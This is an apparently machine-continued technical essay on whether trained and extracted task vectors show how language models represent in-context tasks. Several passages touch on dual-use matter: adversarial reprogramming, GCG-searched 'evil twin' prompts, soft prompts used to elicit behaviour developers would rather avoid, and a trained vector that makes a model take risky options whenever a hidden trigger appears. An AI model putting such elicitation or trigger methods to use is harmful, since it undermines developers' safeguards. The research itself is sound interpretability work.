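This supports the idea that the effect is close to linear, at least for vectors near θ. It fits less well with the idea that the SST-2 vector represents the task. The substitute is built to raise both labels, and its formula contains no information about which reviews are good. If it works as well as the trained vector, the trained vector may do little more than get the model to answer with one of the two labels. That would fit Kwon and colleagues' finding that the model classifies most of these reviews correctly without a vector when only the two labels count.

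The substitute may also be too similar to θ for the test to be informative. Yang and colleagues point out that without the noise, the substitute would be a rescaled θ, so its success would mean nothing. The noise reduces this problem but may not remove it, because θ is still the larger part of every noisy vector and the fit can depend heavily on it. The cosine similarity between θ and θ′ would show how different they are. The fitted matrix W did have some predictive value. Across the 32 layers, the substitute tended to do worse where W predicted a larger difference between the substitute's effect on the labels and the original's (correlation −0.49).

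To see what W does, they split it into two factors:

W = QΣ

Q rotates a vector without changing its length, and Σ stretches it by different amounts in different directions. Applying Q alone to a vector from an early layer turned it towards the unembedding vectors of the label words. The later the layer, the less Q changed the vector's direction. Yang and colleagues infer that the model rotates early vectors towards the label words' unembedding vectors and mainly stretches late vectors, which already point that way.

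Parts of this account would hold for almost any successful vector. W has to map θ to a change that favours the labels because it was fitted to predict that change. We would also expect the rotation to shrink with depth, since fewer layers remain to alter what the residual stream carries. The more specific finding is that the rotation alone accounts for so much of the alignment with the labels.

The account may not extend beyond tasks with fixed label words. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examines vectors trained by reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. Vectors at different layers performed about equally well, but the early vectors did not simply produce the directions of the later ones as they passed through the model. The paper concludes that vectors at different layers use different mechanisms.

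### Whether training keeps finding the same vector

If many unrelated vectors could do a task equally well, we might expect repeated training to find a different one each time. Yang and colleagues trained five vectors for each of seven tasks at the middle layer and compared all 35. Vectors for the same task were similar to each other but mostly not to vectors for other tasks. The main exception was SNLI and RTE, whose vectors were moderately similar. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors represent tasks consistently.

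The comparison measures how reproducible the training procedure is, which depends on the starting values as well as the model. Yang and colleagues give the optimiser, the learning rate and the stopping rule, but not the starting values. If every run started from zero, all five antonym runs would begin with nearly the same gradient. After at most ten rounds of training, they might still be close together even if very different vectors would have worked as well. A shared starting point alone could not separate the tasks, since all 35 vectors would share it, but combined with the same training data within each task it could produce the clusters. Starting the runs from widely separated random vectors would be a stronger test. The clusters were also weaker in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the two Llama 2 models.

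The exception, the similarity between SNLI and RTE, has at least two possible explanations. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the labels "true" and "false", which both datasets use. But both tasks also involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the vectors would also be similar if they represented the task itself. Yang and colleagues found that the vector for capitals scored 0% on SST-2, TREC and antonyms, and no more than 9.4% on any other task. This result can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the capitals task shares neither labels nor subject matter with those tasks. A better test would use two unrelated tasks with the same labels, such as judging sentences about arithmetic and sentences about geography as true or false.

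Even if every training run found the same vector, a model reading examples might not form a single vector for the task. Yang and colleagues' standard procedure trains only one vector, so it returns one even if the model normally uses several. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) studied 3,096 tasks with 30 input-output pairs each and concluded in *One Task Vector is not Enough* that models can use several vectors for different parts of a task. Training also bypasses the step in which the model works out the task from the examples, so following a trained vector through the later layers cannot show how that step happens.

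### The argument from the vector's small size

Another argument can be made without examining the model's internals. Training a task vector for Llama 3.1 8B sets 4,096 numbers and leaves the model's eight billion weights unchanged. If adding the vector makes the model give antonyms, the model's knowledge of antonyms must already have been in its weights, and the vector only led the model to use it.

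A trained vector's small size is not enough to prove that it reveals how the model handles a task, because the vector has room to store all the training answers. At 16 bits per number, it can store 65,536 bits. Picking out one token from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so one-token answers to all 240 training words would need only about 4,100 bits, a sixteenth of the vector's capacity. The argument therefore needs two more premises. One is that the vector works on words it was not trained on, which Yang and colleagues showed. The other is that an ordinary language model has no convenient way to look up answers stored in a vector.

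Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), give some support for the second premise. They studied prefixes, the trained vectors that Li and Liang placed before the text at every layer. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to one word and 20% to another, and a prefix then takes half of the total. The words now receive 30% and 10%, so the first still gets three times as much as the second. If α is the share that goes to a one-vector prefix s,

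new attention to a word = (1 − α) · old attention

and the head's new output, before the output matrix, is

α·W_V s + (1 − α) · old output

This has the same form as Xiong and colleagues' equation for the effect of examples, except that the prefix always adds a vector in the same direction. The prefix cannot change the relative attention the head gives to different words in the text. Longer prefixes could in principle add vectors in different directions for different inputs, but Petrov and colleagues found that the distribution of attention across the prefix hardly varied with the input.

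The first test used a small transformer, with one layer and one attention head, trained for the experiment to sort ten digits in ascending order. It reached 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while training only a prefix gave 0%. The head had learned to attend to small numbers first, and no prefix could reverse that order.

The second model had one layer with four heads. It had learned to sort in ascending order, sort in descending order, add one, or add two, but the input didn't indicate which task to do. It got each task right about a quarter of the time without a prefix, and between 90% and 98% of the time with a prefix for that task. The prefixes moved the activations into separate clusters, one for each task, which is roughly what we would expect if a trained vector selects among skills the model already has.

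A deeper, 40-layer model could also combine skills. After it had learned the same four tasks, a prefix let it sort numbers in ascending order and then add one to each with 93% accuracy, though it had never practised that combination. With a prefix for replacing each number with the count of its occurrences, it reached only 1%. The counting task itself was learnable, since LoRA reached 92% on it in a four-layer model, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%.

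These results cannot simply be transferred to task vectors. Adding θ to the last token changes the query with which that token searches the text. If H combines the head's query and key matrices, the score for a word at position j becomes, again ignoring normalisation,

(h + θ)ᵀ H hⱼ = hᵀ H hⱼ + θᵀ H hⱼ

The second term differs between words, so a task vector can change how much attention they receive relative to each other in a way that a prefix in the same layer cannot. The task vector still acts through the existing matrix H. Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix can also affect attention indirectly, in the next layer, but leave open how far their results apply to large language models.

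They also give a counterexample to the argument from size. They built a transformer in which one trained vector, placed before the input, determines the answer to every possible input token. The vector is a table of answers in which the network looks up the right entry, so the knowledge is in the vector and the weights only provide a way to read it.

Broader theorems support the same conclusion. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer that soft prompts can make approximate any function in a large class, but it also identifies limits for weaker transformers. Petrov's group later proved a similar result for prefixes. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a single attention head is enough for that result, but the proof does not show that training would find the required prefix.

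All these proofs rely on suitable weights. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees that ordinary training produces such weights, or even similar ones, so it studies transformers with random weights instead. If prompts can make even an untrained network approximate arbitrary functions, a working prompt does not in general prove that the model already had the skill. However, universality proofs allow the prompt to be as long as the approximation requires, while a task vector has a fixed size.

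So the skill doesn't logically have to be in the model. But the antonym vector works on new words, and it is hard to see where else that skill could come from. This is evidence that the model can produce antonyms, which the examples in a prompt had already shown. It doesn't show whether the model represents the task as a vector, or whether such a vector would resemble θ at all.

### Behaviour that the training did not reward

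A vector that produces behaviour its training loss never rewarded would be better evidence of a representation the model already had. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found several such vectors. In out-of-context reasoning, a model learns something its training data only implied and applies it to different kinds of question.

In one task, the training data give distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities. The model must then give the city's real name and facts about it. In another, the data show inputs and outputs of a function with a random six-letter name, and the model must describe the function in words or code. In a third, the model is trained to choose either risky or safe options and must then answer questions about its attitude to risk.

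Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, with LoRA. On these three tasks, LoRA in the single best layer did as well as or better than LoRA in every layer. They then recorded what the single-layer version added to the model's activations at 40 tokens, half from a training prompt and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these additions had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so they lay along almost the same line, even though LoRA can add something different at each token. The fine-tuning had in effect learned a steering vector whose strength and sign could vary between tokens.

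Wang and colleagues next trained single vectors from scratch. The vectors also produced out-of-context reasoning and matched or beat LoRA on the three tasks. They suggest, in what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis", that the model already represents the relevant concept and uses that representation in several circuits. Training would find the representation because it helps with the training questions, and the other circuits would then respond to it too.

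The model's description of 3x + 2 in words is stronger evidence than accuracy on new antonyms. The vector was trained only on numerical outputs, so training did not directly reward verbal descriptions, and the guaranteed advantage of trained vectors does not extend to them. The result is hard to explain unless the vector connects with something the model also uses to describe functions.

It is less clear whether that something is a single direction. For cities and functions, the vector is added only to the tokens of the invented name, so it resembles a definition of an unknown word more than an instruction to perform a task. An obvious candidate for such a definition is the activation for the real name minus the activation for the invented one. This difference also works well in early layers. But trained vectors for functions had very low cosine similarity with these differences, and they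 were no more similar to the difference for their own function than to those for other functions.

Vectors trained with different random seeds also had low similarity to each other, so the agreement between runs that Yang and colleagues found is not a general property of trained vectors. Either many directions can express the same concept, or much of each trained vector has little to do with its effect. Anyone who argues that training finds "the" representation would have to allow for one of these possibilities.

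Wang and colleagues' fourth task shows that a trained vector can succeed without this kind of generalisation. The model had to choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe options otherwise. With a constant vector at the last token, it did this with nearly 100% accuracy on new prompts of the same kind. But when they tested whether the model could report having such a trigger, the model with the vector did worse than the original model, and LoRA also failed the test.

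The vector seems to have worked by changing which tokens the last token attended to. When Wang and colleagues restored the last token's original queries in all layers, the trigger no longer had its effect. By contrast, the vectors that Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues studied worked mainly through the outputs of attention heads. In this case, training may have assembled a trigger detector from the model's existing attention patterns rather than found a more general concept, and accuracy on new prompts of the same kind did not reveal the difference.

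## The case that trained vectors show only that some input works

The trigger vector that Wang, Engels and colleagues trained did almost everything its loss rewarded, yet the model could not report having a trigger. A sceptic would read every trained vector this way until somebody shows that it did more. The argument can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

The first premise is that the training loss depends only on the model's outputs. Two vectors that produce the same probabilities for the correct answers therefore have the same loss, whatever the layers in between compute.

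The second premise is that gradient descent searches a space of thousands of dimensions, and no term in the loss keeps the trained vector near activations that the model produces on real prompts.

Premise 3: Many vectors in that space may have a low loss, including vectors the model never produces by itself.

A trained vector that works proves that a suitable vector exists, but not that the model forms this vector, or anything like it, when it reads examples.

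Part of the third premise is trivially true. If a vector gives "sad" a clearly higher logit than every other token, slightly different vectors will too, so there is always a region of working vectors. The premise matters when working vectors lie far apart, as they did when Wang, Engels and colleagues trained with different random seeds. Yang and colleagues do apply weight decay in addition to the loss, but it pulls θ mildly towards zero, not towards anything the model computes.

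The conclusion is hard to dispute, but people can reasonably disagree about how much we learn from the existence of a working vector. That depends on what else trained inputs can make a network do.

### Trained inputs before task vectors

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, made image classifiers count squares without changing their weights. They used six networks trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They placed a 36 by 36 pixel image containing one to ten white squares at the centre of a 299 by 299 pixel image, and trained the pixels of the surrounding frame. Each network had one frame for all images. The first ten ImageNet labels stood for the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

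With the frame in place, the networks counted correctly in 97.6% to nearly 100% of cases. Other frames made them classify handwritten digits with 95–98% accuracy, and small photographs from another dataset, CIFAR-10, with 59–69%. ImageNet training had not included counting squares. The counting results show that some input makes the networks count, but not that the networks represent the number ten as an ostrich.

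Elsayed and colleagues tested whether digits are just similar enough to photographs for a network to reuse what it has learned. They rearranged the pixels of all the digits, which removed their shapes, and accuracy was still about 97%.

The analogy with task vectors has limits. The trained weights evidently mattered, since five of the six architectures reached at most 45% on digits when their weights were random. A frame also has about 264,000 adjustable numbers, about 65 times as many as a task vector for Llama 3.1 8B. So the experiment doesn't show that one vector could get a language model to do something unfamiliar, though it does show that success with a trained input doesn't prove the network could already do the task.

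*Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) extended the idea to text. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixel values can, so text has no direct equivalent of a trained frame. The method instead trains a function that turns each input of the new task into a sequence the classifier accepts. One version needs no access to the classifier's weights and learns only from rewards for correct predictions. Soft prompts later avoided the problem of adjusting words because they enter the model after words have been converted to vectors.

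Unintelligible inputs can also imitate ordinary ones. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started with normal prompts such as "Describe the star formation process." They sampled 100 answers to each from Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, and searched for another prompt p that made the same answers as likely as possible:

maximise Σ log P(answer | p), over the 100 answers

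With enough answers, this amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the model's output distributions for the two prompts. Because p had to consist of real tokens, they could not use plain gradient descent. They instead used GCG, a method that uses gradients to suggest replacements for individual tokens.

For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the answers and asked it for a prompt that could have produced them. For the star prompt, GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The search produced a string of word fragments, some in Cyrillic, with "of stars" in the middle. This string had a divergence of 4.4, so it imitated the original prompt much better than GPT-4's question did. Over 100 prompts, the search did better than GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when it started from that guess, and 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens.

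Changing the loss may not fix trained vectors. Melamed and colleagues searched for inputs that would reproduce the model's own outputs rather than correct answers, and the search still produced strange inputs. The first term of Peng and colleagues' loss for LIVE has a similar target. The search by Melamed and colleagues also had far less freedom than a search over vectors, because it could use only tokens from the vocabulary.

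However, the twins may be less strange than they look. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" still contains "aerate soil". Many twins also work in other models. GPT-4 rated the answers on a three-point scale and gave the top score to 71 of 100 in Vicuna 7B, 75 in Gemini Pro and 36 in Claude 3 Haiku. If the twins worked only because of accidents of Vicuna's weights, we would not expect them to transfer so well. The surviving English words probably explain some of this transfer, but they are unlikely to explain all of the twins' effect. Replacing random tokens did more damage to the twins than to the original prompts, which suggests that the odd fragments matter too.

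### How much one vector can carry

The argument from a vector's small size assumes that a language model can't easily read stored answers out of a vector. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much a vector can contain. For each passage, they put a separate vector in front of the text, where a soft prompt would go, and trained it to make the frozen model predict that passage. They counted a passage as stored if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens.

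Llama 3.1 8B gave these results:

| Text | Longest passage stored | Average gain over the model without the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Published books | 1,568 tokens | 1,094 tokens |
| Fan fiction from after October 2024 | 1,568 tokens | 1,072 tokens |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 623 tokens |

The model's training data may have included the books but can't have included the fan fiction, which appeared after the model's release. The gain is smaller than the length of the passage because the model can predict many words of ordinary prose without the vector. Random words are much harder to predict, and one vector still stored nearly 800 tokens of them.

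In theory, the vector's 65,536 bits could hold about 3,860 tokens, so the gains in the table are between 16% and 28% of the maximum. Kuratov and colleagues also found that the vector reduced the model's total uncertainty about the text by about 4,500 to 4,900 bits for all three kinds of text. The vector could store a passage of any length if the model's uncertainty about it was below this amount. The amount depends on the model as well as the vector. Llama 3.2 1B stored 512 tokens and Pythia 1.4B only 160, although their vectors have the same theoretical capacity.

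Storing the 240 antonyms in Yang and colleagues' training set takes at most about 4,100 bits. A vector therefore has room for all of them in practice as well as in theory, so its size is no longer a reason to think it contains no answers.

This does not show that the antonym vector is a list of answers. A stored passage always comes out in the same order, but the antonym produced has to depend on the query. Kuratov's vector also passes through the whole model, while a task vector at layer 16 has only half the layers left to decode it. Training uses ten rounds of 100 random words, so each training word appears only about four times, which may be too few to store arbitrary pairs. Most importantly, a list would not help with words outside the training set.

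A trained vector could even store the examples themselves. Two hundred pairs such as "hot → cold", at four tokens each, come to about 800 tokens, which should fit into one vector at the input. If the model could use the stored pairs as it uses examples in a prompt, it would also give correct antonyms for new words. The vector would then be a compressed prompt, and we would learn little from it about how the model represents the task after reading the examples. No experiment discussed here shows that this happens. Kuratov and colleagues tested only whether the model could reproduce the text, and they describe the nature of their vectors as largely unclear.

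### Raising the scores of permitted answers

Work on task vectors also supports the sceptical view. Yang and colleagues trained a vector on SNLI and applied it to their other tasks. It scored 46.2% on RTE, 1.3% on capitals, 0.7% on capitalisation, and 0% on SST-2, TREC and antonyms. SNLI's answers are "true", "maybe" and "false", and RTE's are "true" and "false". Yang and colleagues conclude that a vector transfers only as far as the tasks' labels overlap.

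The 46.2% on RTE is well above the zeros but slightly below the 50% or so that random guessing would give, since RTE has only two answers. The simplest explanation is that the vector makes the model answer with one of SNLI's three words and doesn't improve its judgement of the sentences. Some of the answers would then be "maybe", which is always wrong on RTE.

But a vector that transferred real skill could get the same score. If the model answered "maybe" a third of the time and was right in 69% of the other cases, it would score 46%. Counting the "maybe" answers would help decide between these explanations. The prompts for the two datasets are also nearly identical except for the words "or maybe", so what transferred may depend on the shared wording rather than the overlap in labels.

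Vectors near the end of the model provide more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues applied the unembedding to the trained vectors themselves to see which tokens they favoured. For SST-2 in Llama 3 8B, the top ten tokens for the layer 24 vector were all forms of "positive" and "negative", while those for the layer 8 vector were unrelated fragments. The other Llama models showed a similar contrast, but in Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B even the late vectors gave mostly unrelated tokens.

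If a late vector reaches the unembedding more or less unchanged, its effect is, apart from normalisation,

logit(y | x, θ) ≈ logit(y | x) + u(y)·θ

where u(y) is the unembedding vector of answer y. The last term is the same for every review x. It can raise "positive" and "negative" above all other words, but the choice between them depends on scores that the model had already computed. On SST-2 this can be enough, since Kwon and colleagues found that the model mostly ranks the two labels correctly by itself.

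Elsayed and colleagues describe the same limit for linear models. If the output is a weighted sum of the input and the trained part, the trained part can favour one answer over another but "cannot change the way the input is processed." Their networks could count squares only because the trained frame and the image interacted in nonlinear layers.

So a vector can affect the answer in two ways:

logit(y | x, θ) = logit(y | x) + b(y, θ) + g(y, x, θ)

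The term b raises the scores of certain answers regardless of the query. The term g depends on the query, so it can change what the model does with that query. When people say that a task vector makes the model carry out a procedure, they mean that the vector works mainly through g.

For country names and capitals, b is not enough by itself. Raising the same two labels works for every film review, because one of them is always the answer. But if b raises Paris, it raises Paris for Japan too. Yang and colleagues tested the vector on 97 countries not used for training, so something that depends on the country has to select Tokyo for Japan. The vector very probably worked on this task, because it averaged 83.5% over seven tasks. If it had scored zero on capitals, it would have needed about 97% on the other six, which is implausible for SNLI.

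This result could occur even if the vector does not trigger a procedure for finding capitals. The vector might raise the scores of all capitals by a similar amount, if their names have a direction in common. Tokyo would then score highest if the word "Japan" already makes it more likely than other capitals. The model would be retrieving the capital without the vector's help, and the vector would only determine what kind of word it outputs. One could check this by comparing only the capitals' scores when no vector is added, as Kwon and colleagues did with labels. If Tokyo is not already ahead of the other capitals for Japan, the vector must have changed how the model processes the country's name.

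Another experiment by Yang and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. They trained one vector to translate English words into French and another to turn masculine words into feminine ones, then added the two and tested the sum on pairs like "actor" and "actrice". Accuracy was well above that of the model without a vector or with examples in the prompt, although neither vector was trained on the combined task. The vectors may trigger two procedures that the model can combine. Or they may raise the scores of French words and feminine words, so that "actrice" gets both increases.

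### Outputs that trained inputs do not reach

Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order, and no prefix they trained could make it sort them in descending order. This is one counterexample to the idea that the right input can get any behaviour out of any model. If that idea were true, a trained vector's success would mean very little.

In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) looked for limits on what soft prompts can make ordinary language models predict. They chose target probabilities for the next token and trained soft prompts of five vectors to minimize the KL divergence from those targets. The targets differed in entropy, which is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally likely. In GPT-2, Falcon 7B and two Llama 3 models, the soft prompts came close to targets with very low or very high entropy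 but did much worse on those in between.

Wang, Zhu and Shi found that target distributions taken from a language model's own output were easier to reach than random ones with the same entropy. This held even when they shuffled the probabilities among the tokens or took the targets from a different model. The targets were therefore easier at least partly because of the general shape of the distribution, in which a few tokens get far more probability than the rest.

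This result is a rather weak defence of task vectors. Training on correct answers rewards putting nearly all the probability on one token, and the soft prompts succeeded almost perfectly on targets like that. The difficulty with intermediate targets also appeared in models with random weights, so it doesn't reflect anything the models had learned.

The unembedding may cause some of the difficulty. In Llama 3.2 1B, it computes about 128,000 logits from 2,048 numbers, so most combinations of logits are impossible whatever the prompt. A failed search also doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists, and the results sometimes depended heavily on the starting values.

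The experiment was also less demanding than a task, because each soft prompt had to produce only a single distribution, with no query. An antonym vector has to produce a different answer for each of hundreds of words, including words outside its training set. Knowing which tasks of that kind no vector can make the model perform would be more informative.

### Existence as a measurement

A different reply accepts that a trained input proves only existence, and tries to learn something from how large the input has to be. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, defines the conditional distance between a model and a behaviour as

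C = the smallest n for which loss(n) ≤ T

where loss(n) is the loss after training a soft prompt of n vectors, and T is a threshold for success. If a task has no obvious threshold, Nordby looks for the point at which additional vectors stop improving the loss by a meaningful amount.

The experiments used small Pythia models, mostly with 70 to 410 million parameters. Training one vector to make the 410-million-parameter model repeat a single token indefinitely lowered the loss from 19.8 to 0.16, and training four brought it almost to zero. Repeating a string of nine tokens took 64 vectors to reach a similar loss. On chess games, the loss of the 70-million-parameter model fell from 2.99 to 1.95 with one vector and kept falling until it reached 0.99 at about 512 vectors. Even then, the models struggled to produce valid moves.

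Nordby suggests that the models may have no significant ability to play chess, and that the long prompts gradually combine unrelated mechanisms that improve things like the format of the moves. The sceptic suspects something similar of trained vectors in general. Nordby's explanation also suggests testing this suspicion by counting the vectors a behaviour needs, because a behaviour that needs one vector is more likely to be something the model already does than one that needs hundreds.

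The counts are rough. A successful prompt of n vectors shows the distance is at most n, but a failure may mean training stopped too early. On a pathfinding task, the 160-million-parameter model did slightly worse with 64 vectors than with 16, even though the longer prompt had more room to adapt. Nordby attributes results like this to limited computing power, and most prompts were still improving when training ended.

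Nordby calls a behaviour "natural" to a model if it needs only one vector. A more serious difficulty is that Kuratov used one vector to make Llama 3.1 8B recite 792 tokens of random words, which would count as natural by this standard. Counting vectors is too coarse when a single vector can supply more than 4,000 bits. Requiring success on new inputs would exclude recitation, and the antonym vector meets that requirement.

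Counting the bits a vector needs, rather than the number of vectors, would also help. One could round the numbers in an antonym vector more and more coarsely and see when accuracy falls. If the vector still worked with a few hundred bits, it could not be storing 240 arbitrary answers or the examples themselves.

Nordby needs to show only that a working input exists, because the aim is to find out what somebody could get a model to do, including things its developers would rather it didn't. Bailey and colleagues suggest that soft prompts exploit models adversarially, and Nordby answers that this is the goal. If a trained input makes a model produce something dangerous, the danger is the same whether or not the model would form that input by itself. But someone who wants to know how the model learns from examples needs to know whether it forms the vector, and conditional distance does not measure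 that.

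## The case that extracted vectors need the same proof

Extracted vectors may also have this problem. Although they come from activations the model had while reading examples, the model may not have relied on everything in those activations.

Three claims about a task vector are easy to confuse. The vector is present if it occurs in the model's activations on ordinary prompts. It has an effect if injecting it makes the model perform the task. The model uses the vector if the model's answers to ordinary prompts depend on it.

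A model can contain a task vector that it doesn't need. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues analysed simple transformers, with no softmax in their attention, that learn regression problems from examples. When the prompts had blank tokens where a language model's prompt would have arrows, the transformers stored blends of the examples at those tokens. The blends worked as task vectors, but the transformers predicted no better than ones trained without the blank tokens. According to the analysis, the blends become useful when training randomly drops some tokens, because they serve as back-up copies.

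Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found something similar in large language models. They gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models examples of seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, written as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. They then ranked the attention heads by Todd and colleagues' measure of a head's effect on the correct answer, and separately by how well a head's outputs grouped the prompts by relation, regardless of format.

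The top heads in the two rankings were almost entirely different. In Llama 3.1 70B, the rankings shared none of their top 20 heads and only six of their top 100. Injecting a vector summed from the outputs of the heads that grouped prompts by relation had almost no effect on prompts without examples, even though those outputs contained information about the relation.

That vector did work when the prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of 2%, and the vector raised this by 49 percentage points. Opiełka and colleagues also suggest that these heads may belong to a back-up mechanism, in which case testing heads one at a time could miss their contribution. Removing the whole group while the model reads ordinary examples would test more directly whether the model uses them.

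### How much the choices in extraction matter

Extraction also involves choices, and researchers often make them by checking which option gives the best answers. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, write the choice of layer as a formula:

best layer = the l that minimises Σ loss(correct answer, model's answer with the vector from layer l)

The sum runs over many prompts for the same task. Choosing the best layer gives extracted vectors a small version of the guaranteed advantage that trained vectors have, because on the prompts used to choose it, that layer can't do worse than one fixed in advance.

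Extraction involves far less searching than training, though. Choosing one layer out of 32 takes five bits of information, and choosing ten heads out of 448 takes about 66, while a trained vector can hold tens of thousands of bits. Selection can make an extracted vector look somewhat better than it is, but it can hardly produce a working vector from activations that contain no information about the task.

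The choices matter more when researchers draw conclusions about where a task is represented. Injection works best at the layer from which the remaining layers can best use the vector, but the model may normally pass on the task information somewhere else. Prompt format also matters. Yang, Lin and colleagues tried several formats and extraction methods on small transformers and focused on the combination that gave the clearest task vectors. When they put an extra token between input and output, as Hendel's prompts do, they found no evidence of task encoding.

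A separate doubt is that the exact function vector may never occur in the model, because it is made by averaging and summing activations. Only the activations used to make it are known to occur there.

### An extracted vector as one blended example

Dong and colleagues conjecture that an extracted vector acts like a single example made by blending the examples in the prompt. This would limit the tasks the vector can express, and the limit is easiest to see in their simplified transformers.

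Suppose the prompt contains inputs xᵢ with answers yᵢ, all written as vectors. For a new query q, one layer of such a transformer can compute, apart from a constant factor,

prediction = Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · q)

Each example contributes its answer in proportion to how similar its input is to the query. A task vector replaces all the examples with one blend, x\* = Σ βᵢxᵢ and y\* = Σ βᵢyᵢ, where the β are weights. The prediction becomes

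prediction = y\* (x\* · q)

The part in brackets is a single number, so every query gets a multiple of the same answer y\*, which means the mapping has rank one.

Now suppose the task is to switch the case of a letter, with "a" written as (1, 0) and "A" as (0, 1). The examples are a → A and A → a. If the query is "a", the first example contributes (0, 1) and the second contributes nothing, so the prediction is "A", which is correct. If the query is "A", the prediction is "a", which is also correct.

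Blending the two examples with equal weights gives x\* = (½, ½) and y\* = (½, ½). Either query now produces (¼, ¼), which is equally close to both letters, so the output no longer distinguishes between the two cases.

Other weights don't solve the problem in general. If a rank-one mapping sends x to y and y back to x, then x and y must lie on the same line, so y = cx. Applying the mapping twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1. The mapping can therefore swap two vectors exactly only if they are identical or opposite. A negative weight can make the right letter score highest when there is only one pair, but multiples of a single y\* can give the highest score to at most two different letters.

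Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 7B, with ten examples in each prompt. They combined several tasks with their reverses, so that the model had to turn "a" into "A" and "B" into "b" within the same prompt. The table gives accuracy with the examples first and with the extracted vector second:

| Task | One direction | Reverse | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
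| English to French | 83% / 84% | 82% / 70% | 54% / 35% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |

The letter task gives the clearest result. The model switched the case of every letter correctly with the examples in the prompt, but with the vector it could find the right letter and not the right case. On the other tasks, mixing the directions also hurt performance when the model had the examples, so the vector only partly explains the low scores.

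The rank-one formula can't be literally true of Llama 7B. It would rule out ordinary capitalisation too, since that task needs 26 different answers, yet the vector scored 91%. The later layers must contribute their own knowledge of letters. A looser version of the conjecture, that the vector works like one example, is more plausible. Such a vector may be enough to make the model capitalise letters or put them in lower case, but the example "a → A" doesn't determine the right output for "B".

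Even so, the vector usually works better than one real example. With the vector and no examples, Llama 13B scored 85% on grammar tasks and 51% on the mixed tasks, compared with 56% and 45% with one example in the prompt. On factual knowledge, the two were almost equal, at 69% and 70%.

Antonyms are an exception to the failure on swaps. The vector scored 73%, compared with 83% when the model was given examples. The task already runs in both directions, since "happy" becomes "sad" and "sad" becomes "happy". Dong and colleagues explain this as the case where y = −x, which would require words with opposite meanings to have opposite vectors. That is doubtful, because words like "hot" and "cold" occur in much the same sentences. A simpler explanation is that the model has a single operation for finding opposites, and the vector selects it.

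Whatever the explanation, the letter task shows that an extracted vector can leave out something the model uses. The examples in the prompt gave the model everything it needed to switch the case of every letter, but the vector recorded at the final arrow did not contain all of that information. Replacing the activations at every arrow in a prompt with extracted vectors helped a little. With four examples, Llama 13B scored 67.2% on the mixed tasks without an extracted vector, 70.4% with a vector at the last arrow and 72.5% with vectors at every arrow.

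### Learning from examples without a usable vector

Yang, Lin and colleagues found models that learn from examples even though extracting a task vector from them recovers almost nothing. They trained small transformers from scratch on prompts made of numbers. In one task, each input x is a list of six numbers, and the answer is w · x, where w is another list that stays the same within a prompt. To predict the next answer, the model has to work out w, which defines the task, from the examples.

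In a three-layer model, predictions with the extracted vector had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. The vector evidently carried information about w, though ordinary in-context learning was more accurate. In eight-layer models, predictions with the vector were nearly random, even though the models learned well from examples.

Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that deeper models spread the task information over several layers, or compute the answer directly from the examples without first storing w in one place. In some models, the extracted vector was most useful after about four examples and became less useful with more, while predictions from the examples themselves stayed good.

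They then changed the training so that a usable vector would form at a layer of their choice:

loss = loss(answer with the examples) + loss(answer without the examples, with the layer's activation injected)

This method trains the model's weights by gradient descent. The model still computes the vector from the examples, but the second term trains the model to encode the task in that vector. After this training, the extracted vector worked almost as well as the examples, provided the chosen layer was in the middle of the model or later.

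The models trained this way learned from examples about as well as the ordinary ones. So two models can be about equally good at in-context learning even when only one of them has a vector that a researcher can extract and use. The usable vector did help somewhat with unfamiliar prompts. For example, when a task's rule changed after several examples, the models with the extra loss adapted much better.

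Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, describe another reason a model may lack separate task vectors. They trained a small transformer on a mixture of four kinds of regression. It learned three of them, but its activations for the three overlapped heavily. When they removed attention heads one at a time, they found that the same heads mattered for all three. The model probably solved them with one algorithm, so it had little need to represent them separately.

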